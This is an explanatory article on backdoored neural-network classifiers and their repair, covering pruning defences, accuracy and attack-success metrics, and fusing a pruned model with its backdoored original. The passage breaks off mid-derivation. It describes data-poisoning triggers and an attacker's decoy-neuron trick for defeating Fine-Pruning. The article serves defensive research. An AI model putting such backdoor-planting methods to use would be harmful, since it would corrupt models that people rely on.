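# Fusing a Pruned Model with a Backdoored Model: Clean Accuracy, Attack Success and How the Trade-off Is Measured

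## What is a backdoored model, and what do its two scores measure?

A backdoored model is a neural network that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a hidden signal, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier might read clean stop signs correctly but answer "speed limit" for any stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. Since 2017, researchers have published many ways to plant backdoors and to repair the affected networks. One family of repairs prunes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor, which often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and then merges the pruned copy with the backdoored original to recover the lost accuracy. Judging such a repair takes two scores, one for accuracy on ordinary inputs and one for how often the attack still succeeds.

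Most of this research uses image classifiers. A classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class; the class with the highest probability is its answer. Between input and output sit layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of numbers, its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write the outputs of layer *i* as

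$$a_i = \phi_i(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants and $\phi_i$ is the fixed function. Training is a search for weights that keep the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers lie from the right ones, small on a set of labelled examples. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, "a neuron" tends to mean a whole channel: one small filter that sweeps across the picture. Pruning a neuron there removes that filter's entire output.

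A trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell how it will behave by looking at them. People check it by running it on examples instead, and an attacker can exploit their reliance on those tests.

### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two situations that expose a user to backdoors because somebody else produced the weights. The user either pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads a trained one and adapts it to a new task.

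Attackers mainly create backdoors by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some training images and change those images' labels to the target label, the class they want the model to assign to inputs with the trigger. A model trained on the mix of poisoned and ordinary images classifies ordinary images as usual but also learns to associate the trigger with the target label. An attacker who runs the training can also change the training procedure, or adjust the trigger and the weights together. The literature therefore separates data-poisoning attacks, where the attacker changes only the data, from training-controlled attacks.

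An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data alone. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who could only add a few pictures to the training set and knew neither the network nor the rest of the data. They used a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger. After training on a set of roughly 600,000 faces that included 57 altered photographs, the network identified more than 90% of people wearing the sunglasses as the attacker's chosen person.

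The poisoning ratio is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In the sunglasses case it was about 0.01%. Benchmark experiments usually use much higher ratios. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 10% by default in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, which introduced optimal-transport fusion as a backdoor repair. They also varied the ratio for one attack, whose trigger is a small white square in the corner of the image. They did this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Before any repair, the attack succeeded on 95% of triggered images at a ratio of 10%, on 75% at 1%, on 50% at 0.5% and on barely 1% at 0.1%. The lowest ratio amounts to 50 poisoned images, about as many as were enough for the sunglasses attack to work. The difference is probably due in part to the size of the trigger, since the square covers only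 nine of the image's 1,024 pixels.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the user measures accuracy on held-out images that don't contain the trigger, and the attacker keeps accuracy on such images high. In the handwritten-digit experiments by Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. When the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits.

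Their traffic-sign results are slightly less clear-cut. A network without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs. Three backdoored networks, each with a different sticker as its trigger, averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and they classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. In the worst of the three, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A tester who checked the results class by class might have noticed this drop, though not its cause, but it was much less visible in the average.

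### The seven attacks that recur

Fusion experiments mostly use the same seven attacks. The classification in the last two columns largely follows *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with shared code for 20 attacks and 32 defences.

| Attack | What the trigger looks like | Same on every image? | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small bright patch in a corner of the image | Yes | Data |
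| Blended | A second picture, such as a cartoon cat, lies faintly over the whole image | Yes | Data |
| LF (low-frequency) | A faint pattern over the whole image, with gradual changes of shade and no sharp edges | Yes | Data |
| SSBA | A change too slight to see, spread over the whole image | No | Data |
| Trojan | A visible patch on part of the image, with a pattern that the attacker derives from the network itself | Yes | Training |
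| WaNet | A slight bending of the whole image, with nothing added to it | Same bend, different pixel changes | Training |
| Input-aware | A visible pattern on part of the image, generated afresh for each picture | No | Training |

The third column matters for defence because many early defences tried to reconstruct one trigger that would work on every image, which fails when no such trigger exists. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) lists SSBA and Input-aware among the attacks whose trigger depends on the particular input. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) checked that Input-aware triggers do not transfer between images. When they put one picture's trigger on another CIFAR-10 picture, the network still gave the right class 88% of the time.

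An attack that the benchmark classifies as invisible, such as Blended, can still be easy to spot. When Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, asked people to tell altered pictures from genuine ones, they misjudged only 1.4% of the blended pictures, compared with 8.7% of those with a patch and 38.6% of the warped ones. The exact ranking deserves some caution, because Nguyen and Tran were testing their own warping attack and a fainter blend would have been harder to spot. All seven attacks also give the poisoned training images a wrong label, so someone checking the training set by hand could catch a frog labelled "airplane" without seeing any trigger.

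### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images, from classes other than the target, that the network assigns to the target label. Let *f* be the network, *D* the test set of images *x* with true labels *y*, *T*(*x*) the image with the trigger on it, and *t* the target label. Then

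$$\text{ACC} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(x)=y\}|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq t,\; f(T(x))=t\}|}{|\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq t\}|}$$

A defender wants the first high and the second low.

For example, a test set might have 1,000 images in ten classes, 100 per class, with "airplane" as the target label. All 1,000 clean images count towards ACC. The 900 that do not show airplanes also count towards ASR, with the trigger added. The figures below are invented, but they are close to the CIFAR-10 averages that Lin and colleagues report for their method.

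| | Backdoored original | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images classified correctly, of 1,000 | 920 | 890 |
| ACC | 92.0% | 89.0% |
| Triggered images classified as "airplane", of 900 | 873 | 45 |
| ASR | 97.0% | 5.0% |

The repair has stopped 828 successful attacks, but mistakes on clean images have risen from 80 to 110. That three-point drop in accuracy is often worth accepting. It is still an increase of more than a third in mistakes on clean images, which the network's users encounter all day, whereas they may never encounter a triggered image.

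The ASR excludes the 100 airplanes because "airplane" is their correct label, with or without the trigger. Suppose the repaired network labels 90 of the triggered airplanes correctly. Including them would count those correct answers as successful attacks and raise the ASR from 5% (45 of 900) to 13.5% (135 of 1,000). Counted this way, even a network that had never had a backdoor would score around 10%.

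Papers do not always state this exclusion. Wu and colleagues define ASR as the share of poisoned samples classified as the target class. They add that ASR and the share of triggered images classified as their original label cannot sum to more than one. That rule holds in general only if images from the target class are left out. Otherwise, if the target class is airplane, a triggered airplane image that is classified correctly counts towards both rates.

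Even with the exclusion, a network without a backdoor would normally have an ASR above zero. If it misclassified 8% of images, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would label about 0.9% of non-airplanes "airplane". The 1% in the weakest poisoning experiment above is about what such errors would produce, so differences between repairs at that level mean very little.

ASR also doesn't measure which classes the network assigns to triggered images that aren't classified as the target class. If the repaired network classifies a triggered frog as a truck, ASR falls by as much as if it had classified the image correctly as a frog. Recovery accuracy, a separate measure, distinguishes these cases.

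Some attacks have no target label and are meant only to cause a wrong answer. For one such attack, on traffic signs, Liu and colleagues defined success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean ones. This measure has the same name as the one for targeted attacks but is a different quantity, so the two should not be reported in the same table column.

### What the defender has to work with

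Defences can act on the training data, the training process, the trained network, or each input the network receives in use. Fusion is a post-training defence. The defender had no control over the network's training and changes its weights before using it.

Some post-training defences need clean examples as well as the model's weights. Experiments commonly give these data-dependent defences 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Data-free defences need only the weights, so they suit a company that has downloaded a network whose training data is private or gone. However, they cannot use the standard remedy for a damaged network, which is a short round of further training on clean images.

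The defender cannot compute the ASR in either setting, because doing so requires the trigger, which only the attacker has. Liu and colleagues faced this problem with pruning. Attack success collapsed once enough neurons were removed, but a defender could not tell when that had happened and had to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop. A data-free defender cannot measure clean accuracy either. The experimenter can measure both scores, having planted the backdoor and kept a test set. Anyone applying the method to a suspect network has to fix the settings beforehand and trust that they will work on that network too.

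### What fusion is for

The backdoored original has high ACC and high ASR. The pruned model, a copy without the suspect neurons, has low ASR and, very often, reduced ACC. Under the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, the original in the experiments by Lin and colleagues had an ACC of 93.5% and an ASR of 99.9%, and their pruned copy had 69.1% and 4.7%. Under SSBA, pruning cut the ASR to almost zero but also cut the ACC from 92.9% to 40.6%. Fusion computes a single new set of weights from the two networks to try to combine the original's accuracy with the pruned copy's resistance to the attack. But the original's weights hold its backdoor as well as its accuracy, so moving the fused weights closer to them may restore some of the attack.

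## Why is pruning alone not enough?

Pruning a backdoor requires finding the neurons that carry it. Without the trigger, a defender cannot see directly which neurons react to it and has to rank them by indirect signs. Each sign relies on an assumption about backdoors that some attacks violate. Even a perfect ranking would not be enough, because networks often use the same neuron for the backdoor and for ordinary classification, so pruning it damages both.

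### Neurons that clean images leave inactive

Fine-Pruning, which Liu and colleagues published in 2018, starts from Gu and colleagues' observation that some neurons output zero on clean images and become active only when the trigger is present. Liu and colleagues call a neuron with zero output dormant. They assume that a trained network has spare capacity and that the backdoor occupies it. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average output, and prunes neurons from the least active upwards, rechecking clean accuracy along the way. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because pruning later layers has more effect on a network's behaviour.

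The pruning rule was tested on three backdoored networks: a face recogniser with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a sticky note. Plotted against the share of neurons pruned, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) went through roughly three phases. The first neurons pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so both scores stayed flat. The next responded only to the trigger, so ASR fell while accuracy held. Pruning then reached neurons that clean inputs use, and accuracy fell as well. ASR fell sharply after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, depending on the network.

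A defender sees only the accuracy curve, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. This stopping rule works only if pruning removes the backdoor before it lowers clean accuracy that far.

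Liu and colleagues then showed how an attacker can reverse that order. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons and retrains the rest on poisoned data, which forces the backdoor to share neurons with the ordinary task. The attacker then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them dormant on clean inputs. A defender who prunes by activity removes the decoys first, then the neurons that serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task. In the face recogniser, accuracy was already below 23% by the time ASR dropped. In the speech recogniser, accuracy and ASR fell together, and bringing ASR down to 13% cut accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. In the traffic-sign detector, ASR stayed high even as accuracy fell.

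Several later attacks also survive Fine-Pruning. Lin, Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against the seven recurring attacks and one more in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness* (2024), which is separate from their work on fusion. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but ASR was still 99% under both Blended and LF, 84% under SSBA and 71% under Trojan. It fell to about 1% or less under Input-aware and WaNet. These scores were measured only after the final fine-tuning, which can itself revive a backdoor, so they don't prove that accuracy fell before ASR did during pruning. But the procedure prunes until accuracy visibly drops, so an ASR of 99% afterwards probably means that pruning reached its accuracy limit with the backdoor largely intact.

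### Neurons that are unusually sensitive

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for fragile neurons instead of inactive ones. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, then searched for the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks failed at smaller ε than clean ones, and they mostly misclassified images as the target label, even though no image carried the trigger. Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron's output is near zero on clean images, but a modest increase in its weights and bias can activate it.

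Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) turns this into a pruning rule. It learns a multiplier *m* between 0 and 1 for each neuron by solving

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean images, *w* and *b* are the weights and constants, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's number. The first term keeps clean accuracy high. The second penalises the network for keeping neurons that a small perturbation can exploit, and α sets the balance. Wu and Wang pruned the neurons whose multiplier ended below 0.2. The network they used has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so a small set of images is enough to learn the multipliers. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP lowered ASR by 96 points on average across six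 attacks and accuracy by 1.5 points.

Wu and Wang found sensitive neurons in clean networks too, so sensitivity alone does not identify a backdoor neuron. When they searched for damaging perturbations with ten steps instead of one, at ε = 0.4, the ASR remaining after pruning rose from 0.5% to 31% for a Blended attack. So many neurons looked suspicious that the method could no longer pick out the backdoor neurons.

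ANP needs clean images. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, proposed a rule that needs only the weights. They reasoned that a channel which detects a small trigger must react strongly to a small change in the image. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. For a channel deep in a network, an upper bound on this constant is the product of two factors: how much the earlier layers can stretch a change, and how much the channel's own weights can. The first factor is the same for every channel in a layer, so the method, channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP), compares only the second, written σ($W_k$). It prunes channel *k* of layer *l* if

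$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)}) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)},$$

where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of these values within the layer. In other words, CLP removes each layer's outliers. The only setting is *u*, which Zheng and colleagues fixed at 3 for CIFAR-10. The whole procedure took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. When Lin and colleagues tested it two years later, the average ASR after pruning was 78.0%. Many of the attacks were the same in both studies, but ASR after pruning rose from 1.4% to 77.5% for BadNets and from 1.9% to 99.7% for Blended. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network's structure explains the difference, because CLP computes its score on a convolution together with the normalisation step that follows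 it, and their network arranges these steps in a different order. The choice of *u* may also matter. Zheng and colleagues found that values of 3 to 4 suited most networks, but one needed about 9. A defender without data cannot tell which value a suspect network needs.

### Neurons that unlearning exposes

Unlearning adjusts a network's weights to raise its loss on chosen data. A defender who knew the trigger could unlearn triggered images and see which neurons changed. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, RNP, that instead unlearns about 500 clean images until the network does little better than guessing on them. RNP then freezes the resulting weights and learns one multiplier per filter, between 0 and 1, to recover accuracy on the same images. Finally, it returns to the original network and prunes the filters whose multipliers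 ended near zero.

The assumption is that unlearning mostly erases the network's features for clean images and leaves the backdoor in place. The recovery step can only scale whole filters, so it cannot simply restore the lost features. Li and colleagues argue that it has to reuse the backdoor neurons to compensate, and that this lowers their filters' multipliers. In one BadNets network, pruning only 41 neurons was enough to cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.2%.

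RNP did much worse in the tests by Lin and colleagues, who used eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. All figures below are average percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ACC | CIFAR-10 ASR | Tiny ImageNet ACC | Tiny ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.3 | 97.3 | 56.2 | 99.2 |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.8 | 54.7 | 52.1 | 65.1 |
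| ANP | 91.0 | 36.5 | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| CLP | 89.3 | 78.0 | 56.0 | 86.0 |
| RNP | 89.0 | 29.3 | 32.2 | 0.0 |

On Tiny ImageNet, RNP removed almost all of the backdoor but also cut the network's accuracy by more than 40%. Under the Input-aware attack, accuracy fell from 57% to 16%. The other three methods kept most of the accuracy but left much of the backdoor in place. Lin and colleagues, who were proposing a rival defence, mostly ran these methods at a benchmark's recommended settings, so careful tuning might improve some of the results.

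Their own rule also begins with clean unlearning, meaning unlearning on clean images only. They stop when clean accuracy has fallen to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, and then measure how far each neuron's weights have moved. The neuron weight change (NWC) of neuron *k* in layer *l* is

$$\text{NWC}^{(l)}_k=\sum_{i=1}^{I^{(l)}}\left|\theta^{(l)ki}_{ul}-\theta^{(l)ki}_{bd}\right|,$$

where $\theta_{bd}$ is a weight in the backdoored model, $\theta_{ul}$ is the same weight after unlearning, and *I* is the number of weights per neuron. If a neuron has three weights that move from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.3 and 0.1, its NWC is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. The defender ranks all the neurons by this number and treats those at the top as the most closely tied to the backdoor. (Fusion in the data-free setting uses the same ranking but unlearns on random noise.)

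Lin and colleagues justify using clean-image unlearning to find backdoor neurons with an experiment that only someone with the trigger can run. They unlearned the same backdoored networks twice, once on clean images and once on triggered ones, and compared the weight changes. The neurons that changed most in one run also tended to change most in the other. Lin and colleagues call this correlation strong and positive and show it in plots for four attacks, but they give no coefficient. They also ranked neurons by how much the trigger changes their output. The neurons ranked highest by weight change (NWC) overlapped with that list more than those ranked highest by Fine-Pruning, CLP, ANP or RNP.

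This can be reconciled with RNP, even though RNP assumes that clean unlearning leaves the backdoor neurons mostly unchanged. Lin and colleagues found that clean unlearning made neurons respond more strongly to triggered images but hardly changed their response to clean ones. Li and colleagues noticed that a network which has unlearned clean images tends to assign the target label to every input. Both findings are consistent with a network that misclassifies clean images by strengthening its backdoor. The backdoor would then survive unlearning, as RNP requires, even as its neurons' weights change a good deal, as NWC requires.

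The correlation probably weakens when the attacker poisons only a small share of the training data. The defence that Lin and colleagues built on NWC worked less well at a poisoning ratio of 1% than at 5% or 10%, and they suggest that backdoor neurons stand out less when the ratio is low.

### Neurons that do both jobs

Better rankings don't eliminate the drop in clean accuracy. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) deleted single filters from networks with six different backdoors. After each deletion, they measured the increase in loss on clean images and on triggered images, treating the target label as correct for the triggered ones. Deleting some filters, which they call hybrid, increased both losses, so pruning these filters weakens both the backdoor and the classifier.

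A single filter can serve both clean classification and the backdoor because it has many weights. In an invented example, a filter's output raises the score for "airplane", with a weight of 1 on a signal for wing-like edges and a weight of 4 on a signal for a white corner patch. A clean airplane produces an output of 1, and a frog with the patch produces an output of 4. Deleting the filter stops the attack but also removes some of the evidence for real airplanes. Setting only the second weight to zero stops the attack and keeps that evidence. Fine-Pruning's rule would not remove this filter, because it is also active on clean images. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron responds rather than on whether it responds.

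Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of deletion on CIFAR-10. The first zeroed every weight of the top-ranked neurons. The second, which they adopted, took the top 15% of neurons by NWC and zeroed the 70% of those neurons' weights that had changed most. Both reduced ASR to essentially zero. The last two columns show the results of the second version followed by ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images.

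| Attack | Original ACC | ACC, whole neurons zeroed | ACC, selected weights zeroed | ACC after fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 | 69.5 | 80.9 | 90.7 | 1.7 |
| Blended | 93.5 | 76.1 | 82.7 | 91.4 | 6.4 |
| LF | 93.2 | 76.4 | 82.4 | 91.5 | 5.6 |
| SSBA | 92.9 | 74.6 | 83.1 | 91.1 | 7.6 |

Zeroing whole neurons lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points. Zeroing selected weights still lowered it by more than 10 points under three of the attacks and by 9.8 under SSBA. Either the two tasks share individual weights as well as whole neurons, or the ranking still selects many weights unrelated to the backdoor. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases pruning leaves the defender with a damaged network.

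### Pruning with a mask and its inverse

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the overlap between the parts of a model that support the backdoor and those that support classification. The method learns a mask that removes the backdoor and keeps the classifier, together with its inverse, which removes parts that matter to the classifier and keeps the backdoor. "Invertible" refers to this pair of masks, not to the defender being able to undo the pruning.

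Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *a*, assigns the channel to either the main mask or the inverse mask, and the second, *s*, sets how much of it the other mask keeps. If *a* is above 0.5, the main mask multiplies the channel's output by 1 and the inverse mask multiplies it by roughly *s*. If *a* is below 0.5, the roles swap. A channel with *s* near 1 therefore stays active under both masks, and most channels can be part of this shared backbone. Only channels with *s* near 0 are exclusive to one mask.

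The inverse mask helps make up for the missing trigger. The method searches for small changes to clean images that change the full network's prediction, and it favours changes for which the inverse-masked network makes the same wrong prediction. Since that network lacks parts the classifier depends on, these changes probably work through the backdoor and can stand in for the trigger. The method then adjusts the main mask until the pruned network classifies the altered images correctly, and repeats the cycle.

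Dunnett and colleagues tested this method in 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning ratio. With only two clean images per class, its median ASR after repair was 5.6%, compared with 51.4% for ANP, 71.1% for RNP and 29.5% for Fine-Pruning. With 100 images per class, its median was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for ANP, 80.6% for RNP and 12.4% for Fine-Pruning. When clean data was scarce, the method was also better than the strongest fine-tuning defences at restoring the correct label to triggered images.

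Invertible pruning masks still trade clean accuracy for a lower attack success rate. Dunnett and colleagues' medians suggest that the masks lose more accuracy relative to other pruning methods than the marginal amount they describe. On their measure of lost accuracy, where 0 means no loss, the masks scored 17.3 with two images per class and 6.5 with 100. ANP and RNP scored 0.0 in both settings, apparently mainly because they often pruned too little to affect either the clean task or the backdoor. With 100 images per class, the best fine-tuning defence also scored 0.0, and its median attack success rate was 3.3%.

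### Why fine-tuning needs clean images

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean images that usually follows pruning, is rarely a complete defence on its own. Liu and colleagues explain that training changes only the weights of neurons that are active on at least one training input, so fine-tuning does not change the backdoor neurons if they are dormant on clean inputs. On the speech recogniser, fine-tuning alone reduced ASR from 77% to 44%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 2%.

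Fine-tuning depends on labelled examples because it moves each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss on them. With too few, the network learns features that fit those images but generalise badly. Wu and Wang fine-tuned backdoored networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images without pruning them first. The networks lost 3.5 points of accuracy on average, and 47% of Blended attacks still succeeded. Larger training steps reduced the attack success rate to 10% but doubled the accuracy loss to 7.0 points. The full defence of Lin and colleagues, which combines NWC with a modified form of fine-tuning, had an average accuracy of 92.2% with 5,000 clean images, 91.7% with 2,500, 89.6% with 500 and 86.4% with 250. Under BadNets, its accuracy with 250 images was 81.1%, about the same as that of the network pruned using 2,500 images and not fine-tuned.

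Fine-tuning can also bring back part of the attack. In the table above, ASR rose from zero to as much as 7.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on only clean images. Lin and colleagues penalised large gradients during fine-tuning, which kept ASR between 1.4% and 2.6% under the same four attacks.

A data-free defender has no images for choosing which channels to prune or for repairing the model afterwards. CLP can identify which channels to remove without data, but it does not repair the damage caused by removing them. Fusion uses the original backdoored model's weights, instead of training data, to repair that damage.

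## When can two networks be averaged?

Averaging two networks means averaging each weight in one with the weight in the same position in the other. This works when neurons in matching positions have roughly the same function. Separately trained networks rarely meet that condition, even if they produce the same outputs. A pruned model and its backdoored original meet it because the pruned model is a copy of the original with some neurons removed. However, their average contains a weakened version of every neuron the defender pruned.

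### The straight line between two networks

Listing a network's weights in a fixed order gives one long vector, θ, which is a point in weight space. Linear interpolation follows the straight line between two such points:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\lambda\,\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_B.$$

At λ = 0 this is network B, at λ = 1 it is network A, and at λ = 0.5 it is their plain average. Every point on the line is a network that can be run and scored like any other.

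The loss barrier measures how much worse the networks along the line are than the two at its ends. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, define it as

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta(\lambda))-\big(\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

The subtracted term mixes the two networks' losses in the same proportions used to mix their weights. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a solution that training has reached. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that researchers commonly take this to mean that both networks lie in the same loss basin, a region of weight space where nearby models all have low loss.

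Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how much training two networks must share to be connected in this way. They made two copies of an untrained network and trained both on the same images in different random orders. For every network except a small one for handwritten digits, error along the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. They then tried copying the network partway through training. For ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, the barrier on CIFAR-10 almost vanished when they made the copies after 3% of training. A larger network on ImageNet, a much bigger dataset, needed 20%. Copies made later had less time to drift apart, but the CIFAR-10 results were the same when they trained every copy for the full length after the split.

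A pruned model shares all of its original's training, so it starts from a much better position than any pair in that experiment.

### Why two identical functions can average to zero

A tiny network shows how averaging can fail. It has one input *x*, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The hidden weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are also (1, −1), so the network computes

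$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)=x.$$

For *x* = 3 the hidden neurons output 3 and 0, and the result is 3. For *x* = −2 they output 0 and 2, and the result is −2.

Swapping the two neurons gives hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1). The function is still *x*, because the same two terms are added in a different order. But averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Elsewhere on the line the output is (1 − 2λ)²*x*, which is *x*/4 a quarter of the way along. With squared error loss and a test input of *x* = 1, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle.

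Reordering a layer's neurons, and the next layer's weights to match, doesn't change what the network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and nothing in training makes two networks end up with the same one. The straight line in weight space between two reordered versions of one trained network tends to cross a high barrier in loss, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024).

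Rescaling can also make averaging fail. Multiplying the hidden weights by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves *f*(*x*) = *x*. Averaging that version with the original gives hidden weights (5.5, −5.5) and output weights (0.55, −0.55), which compute 3.025*x*. The error grows without limit as the factor increases. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves more generally that rescaling alone can make the barrier arbitrarily large.

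### Aligning the neurons first

Neuron alignment reorders one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. One approach runs both networks on the same images and pairs neurons whose outputs are similar. Another compares the neurons' weights, which requires no images.

Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, proposed a more flexible method, usually called OTFusion. It treats each layer of network A as a set of piles of mass, one pile per neuron, and looks for the cheapest way to move them onto the neurons of network B. The cost $C_{ij}$ of moving mass from neuron *i* to neuron *j* is the distance between their incoming weights (or between their outputs, if images are available). The transport map *T*, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from *i* to *j*, solves

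$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j T_{ij}=\alpha_i,\;\;\sum_i T_{ij}=\beta_j,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the mass at neuron *i* of network A and $\beta_j$ the mass that neuron *j* of network B must receive. Singh and Jaggi give every neuron in a layer the same mass.

OTFusion works through the network layer by layer, starting at the bottom. At each layer, it first rearranges A's incoming weights to match how it rearranged the neurons below. It then solves for *T*, builds an aligned neuron for each position *j* by mixing A's neurons in the proportions $T_{ij}/\beta_j$, and averages it with B's neuron at that position. In the two-neuron example, matching neurons in the same position has a transport cost of 2, while matching neurons in opposite positions has a transport cost of 0. The map therefore undoes the swap, and the averaged network computes *x* again.

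If A and B have the same number of neurons, all with equal mass, the solution can be a simple reordering. If A has three neurons and B has two, each of A's neurons holds a third of the mass and each of B's must receive half, so at least one of A's neurons has to be split. Splitting neurons lets OTFusion combine layers of different sizes, which plain averaging cannot do.

Singh and Jaggi tested the method on separately trained pairs of two standard convolutional networks, using CIFAR-10.

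| Network | Accuracy of the two originals | Plain average | OTFusion | OTFusion, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 90.3, 90.5 | 17.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| ResNet18 | 93.1, 93.2 | 18.5 | 77.0 | 93.8 |

Alignment preserved most of the accuracy, but the fused ResNet18 was still 16 points less accurate than either original until Singh and Jaggi trained it further on images.

Singh and Jaggi also used OTFusion to repair pruned networks, without images or further training. Removing 90% of the filters in one layer of VGG11 cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 81.5%, and fusing the original into the smaller network raised it to 89.4%. This is close to what a backdoor defender wants, but Singh and Jaggi pruned to save computation, and the filters they removed held nothing harmful.

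Alignment is sometimes unnecessary. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) averaged separately trained ResNet-20 networks that were 32 times wider than usual. Accuracy at the midpoint was 2.7 points below that of the originals without reordering and 5.1 points below with it. The merged network behaved much like an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their outputs. Reordering isn't enough for transformers, the architecture behind language models, because their internal signals can also be rotated without changing the output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) learned such transformations for both networks at once and got near-zero barriers for language models with 160 million parameters.

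### Averaging a pruned copy with its original

None of this matching is necessary when pruning sets neurons to zero and leaves the rest in place. Let $w_j$ be the weights of neuron *j* in the backdoored model. In the pruned copy they are still $w_j$ if the defender kept the neuron and 0 if the defender pruned it. Plain fusion with balance coefficient λ gives

$$\lambda w_j+(1-\lambda)w_j=w_j\quad\text{for a kept neuron,}$$

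$$\lambda\cdot 0+(1-\lambda)w_j=(1-\lambda)w_j\quad\text{for a pruned neuron.}$$

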